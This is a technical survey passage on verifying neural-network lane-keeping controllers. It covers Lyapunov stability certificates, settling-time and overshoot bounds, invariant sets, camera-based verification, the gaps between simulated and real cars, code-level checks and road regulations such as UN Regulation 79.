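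- A second loss function measures the consequences of an error. It takes the network's steering angle as the first move, lets the MPC plan the best continuation, and computes how much the total cost has risen.
- A penalty grows without limit as the network approaches the point at which the stability condition fails. If an update crosses that point anyway, the program moves the weights to the nearest certified ones.
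- Only certified networks may drive the car to collect new training data.

After retraining, the network trained with both losses had the lowest lateral error of the six on the small model car, at 3.9 cm, compared with 4.2 cm for the MPC it had copied.

No network can satisfy the certificate's stability condition as printed. The condition bounds every unit by lines with slopes 0 and 1, so it must also hold when all units output zero and the wheels point straight ahead. A car that is parallel to the lane and 10 cm off the line then stays 10 cm off, so V stays the same, but the condition requires V to fall. The first diagonal entry of the printed matrix is zero, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue can't be negative. Yet Vu and colleagues list largest eigenvalues between −0.021 and −0.036 for their six networks. Those numbers must come from a different calculation, and until it is explained,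 they are not evidence of stability. Yin and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a lower slope of zero is too coarse for this kind of analysis.

Correcting the matrix would still leave two problems. The certificate describes a network that receives four state variables, but the network on the car has eight inputs. The size of the eigenvalue is also not a safety margin, because multiplying P and all the multipliers by ten makes the eigenvalue ten times as large without changing anything about the car.

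### Exact descriptions and network verifiers

For ReLU units, an exact description can replace the pair of lines. The output w of a unit with input v is the only number that satisfies w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0. Sum-of-squares methods work with such polynomial conditions. They use a semidefinite program to search for a way to write the required decrease in V as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. V can then be a polynomial of higher degree, and can even depend on the outputs of the network's hidden units.

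Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, also optimize the estimated region of attraction directly, whereas earlier versions first found V and then searched for its largest usable level set. They introduce substitutes for tanh that have an exact polynomial description, so the engineer has to train the network with those units from the start. The car model must also be polynomial, which rules out the full bicycle model, with its sines and tangents, but not the linear model. Deciding stability is NP-hard even for a network with a single unit, so no method will be fast in every case.

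A third approach represents V as a neural network and trains it together with the controller. The training procedure searches for states at which V does not decrease and adds them to the training data. After training, a network verifier tries to prove that no such states remain. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports one experiment in which the search kept finding counterexamples when V had to decrease throughout the training region. The paper uses a less demanding formulation, whose verified conditions apply within the estimated region of attraction.

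Steering along a path is a standard test for these methods, and the certified regions have grown. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) obtained a larger region than the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical linear controller, even though it learned the vehicle's equations from data. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) obtained a region several times larger than in earlier work, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* later obtained the largest region of the methods it compared. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains on errors of up to 3 in each variable, then extends the certified region ring by ring to at most 9.

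These numbers are of little use for judging lane keeping, where the starting errors are small and must be corrected quickly. A yaw error of 3 radians means the car is pointing almost backwards, and 9 radians is nearly one and a half turns. The vehicle in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) drives at 2 m/s around a circle with a radius of 10 m, which is realistic for a slow robot. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) uses a speed of 6 and a radius of 1. If the units are metres and seconds, the car needs 36 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than four times what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

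Tight settling bands are also hard to verify for numerical reasons. Close to the target, V and its rate of decrease are both nearly zero, so a small bounding error can hide the decrease. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) excludes a ball of radius 0.2 around the target when it checks a path-following vehicle. This doesn't affect the proof that the vehicle never leaves the larger certified set, which is bigger than the sets for LQR and an earlier neural method. But 0.2 m is eight times the 2.5 cm settling band, so such a check alone can't show that a car settles within the band.

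### From a certificate to a settling time

The certificate gives a deadline only if it guarantees a minimum rate at which V falls. The analysis by Yin and colleagues does not require any particular rate. One way they enforce the strict inequality is to require a margin of one millionth. With a matrix P as large as theirs, V could take more than nine hours to drop by 90% if it fell by only that margin at each 0.02-second step. The real loop is surely far faster, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

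*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) puts a rate into the condition by requiring V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) for some ρ below 1. After k steps, V is at most ρᵏ times its starting value. V also lies between λ_min|x|² and λ_max|x|², where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. Together, for steps of length T, these give

$$|x(t)|\le \kappa\,e^{-\alpha t}\,|x_0|,\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}},\qquad \alpha=-\frac{\ln\rho}{2T}.$$

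The lateral deviation is never larger than |x|, so the car is inside a band of half-width b for good once the right-hand side has dropped to b. The settling time is therefore at most

$$t_s=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\kappa\,|x_0|}{b}.$$

In a corner of the region that Fan and colleagues tested, where e1 = 0.3 m and e2 = 0.2 radian, |x₀| is 0.36. With κ = 3, α = 1.5 per second and a band of 0.025 m, the formula gives 2.5 seconds. The certificate therefore can't prove the 2-second requirement φ_settle from there, even if the controller meets it. Proving it would require α to be at least 1.9 per second with the same κ, or κ to be at most 1.4 with the same α.

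This does happen with controllers that meet the requirement. An earlier example, with a damping ratio of 0.7 and a natural frequency of 3 per second, settles within the required time from every start in the region. Its best values are κ = 7.1 and α = 2.1, which give a time of 2.2 seconds for the same corner.

Much of the loss comes from |x|, which adds metres to radians. At 15 m/s a small yaw error soon becomes a large offset, and κ has to cover that. For the slower controller and the start of the worked response (e1 = 0.3 m, e2 = −0.03 radian), the bound depends heavily on how the engineer measures the state:

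| Bound based on | Settling time |
|---|---|
| e1 in metres and e2 in radians (κ = 7.6) | 3.0 s |
| e1, and e2 multiplied by 6 m (κ = 2) | 2.2 s |
| V itself, with no conversion to a norm | 1.66 s |
| The actual run | 1.65 s |

So an engineer who has P should work with V directly. The certificate for the slower controller then proves φ_settle for every start where the square root of V is at most 0.50 m. These starts make up 31% of the region that Fan and colleagues tested, while calculating the runs directly shows that 43% of the region passes. The gap would be larger for a network, because the bounds on its units usually lower the rate that the program can guarantee.

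### Why overshoot is harder

The same inequality bounds the car's lateral error. Since the exponential never exceeds 1, |e1| is at most κ|x₀|, or 1.08 m in the example with κ = 3. This bound is larger than the 0.75 m of room on each side of a car in the lane used by Ye and colleagues.

A quadratic V has the same value at x and −x, so a level set that contains a start 0.3 m to the left also contains a state 0.3 m to the right. If V is used only as a barrier that the car can't cross, it can't prove an overshoot below 100% of the starting offset, however good the controller is.

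In the worked response, adding the decay rate tightens the bound on overshoot from 100% to 40% of the starting offset. The level set limits the sideways speed to 0.75 m/s at first, and this limit shrinks along with V. The car therefore needs at least 0.61 seconds to reach the line, and by then V allows at most 0.12 m on the far side. The actual overshoot is 0.037 m, which meets the 5 cm limit, but the bound is still too loose to prove this. An asymmetric V, or reachable sets for the first second or two, would suit the overshoot requirement better.

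### A lateral bound for all time

Level sets are better suited to a plain lateral bound. Each is an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant set contains the starting state and lies within 0.75 m of the line, the car stays within 0.75 m of the line forever.

For the slower linear controller, the level set of V that just touches 0.75 m contains 49% of the region tested by Fan and colleagues. In the linear model, the car stays within 0.75 m from more than 99% of the starting points in that region. V is good for proving how fast the car converges, but e1² + 36e2² is better for proving a lateral bound. This function never increases, although its rate of decrease is not guaranteed, and its level set contains 61% of the region.

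The imitation method of Yin and colleagues constrains the certified ellipse to within 2 m of the target laterally. A car 2 m off the centre of a 3.5 m lane is mostly in the next lane, so this bound does not ensure that the car stays in its lane. But the limit is an input to the program, so an engineer could set it to 0.75 m and accept a smaller certified region.

Two lane-keeping examples compute invariant sets in a different sense. In both, the neural network models the vehicle, or part of it, and the set is control invariant, meaning that from every state in it some permitted steering angle leads back into the set. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* computes one as follows:

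1. Start with all safe states, divided into boxes.
2. For each box, look for one steering angle that takes every state in the box back into the current set, using bounds on the network's output.
3. If no angle works, split the box and try the pieces, down to a minimum size. Remove the pieces that fail.
4. Repeat with the smaller set until nothing more has to go.

The procedure must end, because there are only finitely many smallest boxes. Any box that remains has a safe steering angle. An MPC that keeps its predicted states within the remaining boxes can't drive the model into a position with no safe move.

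Ye and colleagues model the vehicle with ordinary equations plus a network that corrects them. Their method sorts boxes of states into those inside the largest control invariant set, those outside it and those still undetermined. For each box, they bound the next state by functions that are linear in the steering angle. With these bounds, the test result can change at only finitely many angles, which divide the steering range into pieces, so testing one angle from each piece is enough.

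A given lane keeper may choose a bad steering angle in a state from which a good one exists, so these results do not verify it. No controller, however, can keep the car within its bounds from the outside boxes. The earlier calculation with 8 m/s² of grip suggests where these boxes lie. At 15 m/s, starts from which the car must cross the 0.75 m limit make up about 1% of the region tested by Fan and colleagues, and they are at the two corners where the car is off-centre and heading further out.

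The inside boxes can support a proof about a real controller if the engineer changes step 2 so that the program bounds the steering angles the lane keeper itself would choose in each box, instead of searching for one that works. The program keeps a box only if all of those angles lead back into the set. Any boxes that remain prove a lateral bound that holds for all time for that network on that model of the car. Alternatively, the original set can serve as a filter during the drive, replacing the network's angle with the stored one whenever the network would steer the car out of the set.

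## From the verified model to a real car

A proof that a controller keeps a car in its lane holds only for the equations it uses. On the road, the controller also depends on a sensor to locate the car, on tyres that follow those equations only roughly, and on compiled code that may not match the design. Researchers have mostly examined these differences one at a time, and none of the studies below used a full-size car.

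### What a camera does to the starting region

When the network's input comes from a camera, a starting region in e1 and e2 no longer determines what the network receives. An image has thousands of pixels, and the same position looks different at night, in fog or under a low sun.

Most image verifiers let every pixel vary independently by a small amount. As Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), if the allowed variation is large enough to include a night-time image, it also includes images that no camera can form. A function that generates the image from a few variables solves this problem. Combining it with the steering network gives a controller that again has only a few inputs.

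In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) learn such a function from images of a track in the CARLA simulator. They use a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image of 5,120 grey pixels to eight numbers and a second network rebuilds the image from them. They attach the second network to the steering network, and a network verifier bounds the steering command over regions of the eight-number space.

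Two of the five requirements concern the direction of steering, and the other three require the command to stay within a range. Two networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, met all five on clean images, and each check took less than a second. Checking the direction requirements on the pixels themselves took 7 to 11 times as long. When brightness varied by up to 20%, NvidiaNet failed the requirement for commands between 0.1 and 0.4. ResNet18 met all five requirements up to 40%, but at 50% it failed the same requirement and one of the direction requirements. NvidiaNet also failed under motion blur of three or four pixels, while ResNet18 passed at every blur level tested.

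These checks cover single steering outputs, with no car model, so a network could pass them all and still weave across the lane. The regions may also be partly circular, because the printed formula groups images by the network's own command, although the text elsewhere uses the commands of the simulator's autopilot. If the experiments followed the printed formula, a network that steers the wrong way on a whole group of images would still pass.

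### Closing the loop through a generated image

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, do check the closed loop. Their tasks are landing a simulated aircraft, following a lane in CARLA and following a lane with a small physical car. A generator network produces an image from the car's state and a random vector z, which represents appearance, such as the lighting. For one starting state, the program bounds all the states that the car can reach in K steps, whatever the value of z, and checks them against the safety limit. It repeats this for N random starts. If V of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ,

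$$P(\text{a random start is safe})\;\ge\;\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The guarantee covers the worst case for appearance but is statistical over the starting states. Even if every tested start passes, the formula requires 738 of them to claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of starts would pass, compared with 59 for the exact count used earlier. Each start requires a reachability computation. Ma and colleagues also make the network easier to verify by penalizing wide bounds during training and training more often on starts that are hard to prove safe. They report considerably stronger safety properties than earlier vision-based methods.

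The proof assumes that for every state and every real appearance, some z generates an image within a distance ε of the real one. The program then has to verify all images within ε of the generated ones. Photographs can show that ε is too small, but not that it is large enough for every road and all weather.

A good visual match is not enough to justify a small ε. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard fog formula that reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.848), but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

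In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves or rotates in the image as the state changes, instead of using a learned generator. This gives upper and lower bounds on every pixel as linear functions of the object's movement. Their program passes these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to get closed-loop reachable sets. They tested it on three standard control problems (a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and a two-link arm) with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels.

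None of these tasks involves driving, but the idea could carry over. On a flat road, moving the car sideways shifts each point of the road in the image in proportion to its distance below the horizon, which is a simple shear. A shear would not describe shadows, hills or other traffic. Verification would also be slow, because bounding one image of the largest size took 4 to 26 seconds, so the 150 steps of φ_settle would take between 11 and 65 minutes for each starting box. The bounds also loosen with each step.

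Newer work builds on similar camera models. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a deterministic model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps random variables for appearance, divides the starting region into cells, and uses falsification and forward and backward analysis to resolve each cell.

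### Weather as a single variable

Ghalan and colleagues represent a change in weather or light with one number. They render two images from the same camera position, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and the number sets the blend between them. The verification covers every blend, from fully clear to fully degraded. Their four networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, drove on a highway and an urban arterial road in CARLA. For the arterial road, computing bounds at 133 camera positions took minutes on one graphics processor.

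The bounds showed, without any further driving, which conditions caused a network trained only on clear images to fail. For one network, checking only the rendered conditions would have missed the worst case, which occurred at an intermediate strength. Ghalan and colleagues call the evidence for failures between test cases preliminary. A blend also only approximates the weather, since an equal mix of day and night may not look like dusk.

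Each bound applies to one image, so a separate calculation has to connect it to the lateral deviation. In the kinematic model, a constant steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves a centred car sideways by

$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta .$$

The lane leaves 0.668 m on each side of the car. At 8.9 m/s, Ghalan and colleagues tolerate a lasting steering error of 1.2% of the 70° limit, or 0.84°, which corresponds to a T of about 1.85 seconds. They fitted T to the highway runs and reused it on the arterial road, so this part of the argument is an estimate, not a proof.

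The tolerance also looks too large. By the time the error ends, the car has used up the whole 0.668 m and is still moving outwards at 0.7 m/s, so it would cross the marking. The formula also assumes that the car starts in the centre. A car that starts 0.3 m off-centre has 0.37 m left, which lowers the tolerance to 0.46°.

### A racing car, verified and then driven

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, compared proofs with physical runs. They trained networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through a hallway with right-angled turns at up to 2.4 m/s. The networks take as input 21 distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner, rather than an image. Each distance can be calculated from the car's position, its heading and the positions of the walls. The requirement was that the car stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, starting from anywhere in a 20 cm range.

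The verifier checked this range in pieces 0.5 cm wide, or 0.2 cm where the wider pieces failed. The average time per piece ranged from one to six hours, depending on the network. The verifier completed proofs for ten of the 12 networks. For the other two, it was still running after ten hours on pieces 0.1 cm wide.

Each network then drove in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with those surfaces exposed. A reflected laser beam makes a wall look like open space. The table gives the number of runs without a collision.

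| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, proved in 0.5 cm pieces | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Three, proved in 0.2 cm pieces | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings match the model. Their counts support the weaker claim that most runs were safe where the LiDAR model was accurate, since the two networks without a proof did at least as well there as the other ten. The physical test also used a looser safety standard than the proof, because a car that passed 5 cm from a wall still counted as safe.

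With the surfaces exposed, networks that were easier to verify seem to have done better, but the training method may explain this. All six networks trained with TD3, a refinement of DDPG, were verified in 0.5 cm pieces, and they were safe in 50 of 60 runs. Only one DDPG network was verified in pieces of that size. It was safe in 2 of 10 runs, while the other DDPG networks were safe in 20 of 50.

Adding the fault to the simulator reproduced much of the pattern. With five laser readings missing near the turn, four of the networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car with the surfaces exposed, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs. The proofs did not hold on the real car largely because the model left out a fault that an engineer could have described. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that handled the fault.

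### Widening a guarantee for a stated shift

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) relaxes the usual conformal assumption that real and simulated runs share one distribution, and allows the two distributions to differ by up to a stated amount τ. One of its measures of this difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If τ is 0.225 by this measure and a set contains 99.5% of simulated runs, the set must contain at least 77% of real runs.

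Their method trains a network to predict a whole run from its starting state, computes the reachable set of the predictions, and widens that set by a conformal margin. To guarantee a 77% probability that the widened set contains a run in deployment, the method uses the margin that gives 99.5% in simulation.

They tested this on a quadcopter and an unstable oscillator, using a second simulation in place of the real system. For the oscillator, the second simulation had 38% more noise, which produced a shift of about 0.21. The widened set contained 96% of the new runs. Without the correction, a set built to contain 77% of runs contained only 57% of them.

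The engineer has to supply τ, and the guarantee is void if the real shift is larger. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the shift from 300,000 runs of each system, which is not feasible for a car. If τ is 0.05 or more, no number of simulations can give a 95% guarantee on the road when the shift is measured by total variation. Total variation also ignores how far apart the simulated and real runs are. If a simulated car always settles exactly on the line and the real one settles 1 mm to the left, the total variation between them can be at its maximum, although the difference is harmless.

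An engineer who has the car can run the 59-run test on it without assuming anything about the simulator. At 15 seconds each, the runs take about 15 minutes of driving, plus the time to set up each start. But they cover only the road, tyres and weather of that day, so the result may not hold if those conditions change.

### Verifying the code

Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, verify the C++ program instead of a formula. Their framework, CoCoSaFe, treats adaptive cruise control, which sets the acceleration, separately from lane keeping, which sets the curvature κ of the car's path. A contract connects the two controllers:

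$$v\le\sqrt{g\mu/\kappa},$$

where g is gravity and μ the tyre grip, set at 0.8. At 130 km/h, this allows bends with a radius of 166 m or more.

For 13 speeds, they compute a control invariant set that lies within 2 m of the lane centre. A bounded model checker, which searches all executions of a program up to a fixed length, then looks for a state in this set from which the code steers the car out of the set. Checking a single 0.2-second step from every state in the set is enough. The tool also finds programming errors such as numerical overflow.

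Only one of the three lane-keeping controllers, a model predictive controller, passed verification, after 7.8 minutes. The proportional-integral controller and the Stanley controller, a geometric rule, failed at fairly high speed with a large initial yaw error. Doubling one of the Stanley controller's gains from 2 to 4 made it pass.

None of the three is a neural network. The only network in the study handles cruise control and has 30 hidden units. The model checker timed out on it after an hour, so Nenchev and colleagues checked two individual states with the real network, checked the surrounding code with a tiny substitute, and gave the real network to a dedicated verifier. This produced a counterexample in 21.4 minutes, in which the car brakes too little. MathWorks' DQN lane keeper is not much larger, so a similar check looks feasible, although the state would have to include the controller's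 accumulated errors.

A controller can pass in this framework and still let the car leave its lane, because the limit is 2 m. The analysis also assumes perfect perception. As printed, the contract limits the speed for a given curvature, but the lateral model lets the lane keeper command a curvature of up to 0.15 per metre at any speed. At 130 km/h, that curvature would require almost 200 m/s² of sideways acceleration, 25 times the grip in the contract. The high-speed safe sets may therefore include states from which no real car could recover.

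### What the rules require

Road regulations use simpler criteria than the research. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, has included limits for lane-keeping assistance since 2017. The manufacturer declares a maximum lateral acceleration, which may not exceed 3 m/s² for passenger cars, and the car must stay between the lane markings in bends up to that value. The lateral jerk, the rate at which this acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. In the test, the car drives through a bend at constant speed with a lateral acceleration of 80 to 90% of the declared maximum.

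Nenchev and colleagues place their lane keepers closest to category B2 of UN Regulation 79, which is for systems that steer for long periods without driver input. The regulation reserved that category without setting requirements for it. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, at up to 60 km/h originally and up to 130 km/h since January 2023. It requires the system to keep the front tyre from crossing the outer edge of the lane marking and to aim for a stable lateral position, but it sets no numerical limit for stability. ISO 11270, a 2014 standard for lane-keeping assistance, also limits lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² and lateral jerk to 5 m/s³.

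None of the three limits overshoot or settling time, and none requires a formal proof. Regulation 157 accepts simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulated results agree with physical tests. ISO 26262, the general standard for functional safety in cars, recommends formal verification, among other methods, but doesn't require it. Ghalan and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and newer standards, such as ISO 21448, ISO 8800 and UL 4600, rely on engineers being able to list the ways a component may fail, which is hard for a network that steers from images.

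The ban on crossing the marking limits a typical car in a typical lane to a lateral deviation of about 0.7 m. This limit is stricter than the 2 m in CoCoSaFe and the 2.25 m in the CARLA risk study, but far looser than the 2.5 cm settling band.

The research formulas don't include the acceleration limit, and adding it would change some of the results. In the kinematic model at 15 m/s, a limit of 3 m/s² restricts the steering angle to about 2.1°, which leaves the DQN only five of its 31 angles. At one corner of the region that Fan and colleagues tested, the car starts 0.3 m from the lane centre with its nose turned outwards by 0.2 radian. At 3 m/s², it needs a second to stop moving outwards and ends up 1.8 m from the centre. In the linear model, no controller that respects the limit can meet φ_settle for about a tenth of the starting points in that region, even if it could change the steering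 instantly.
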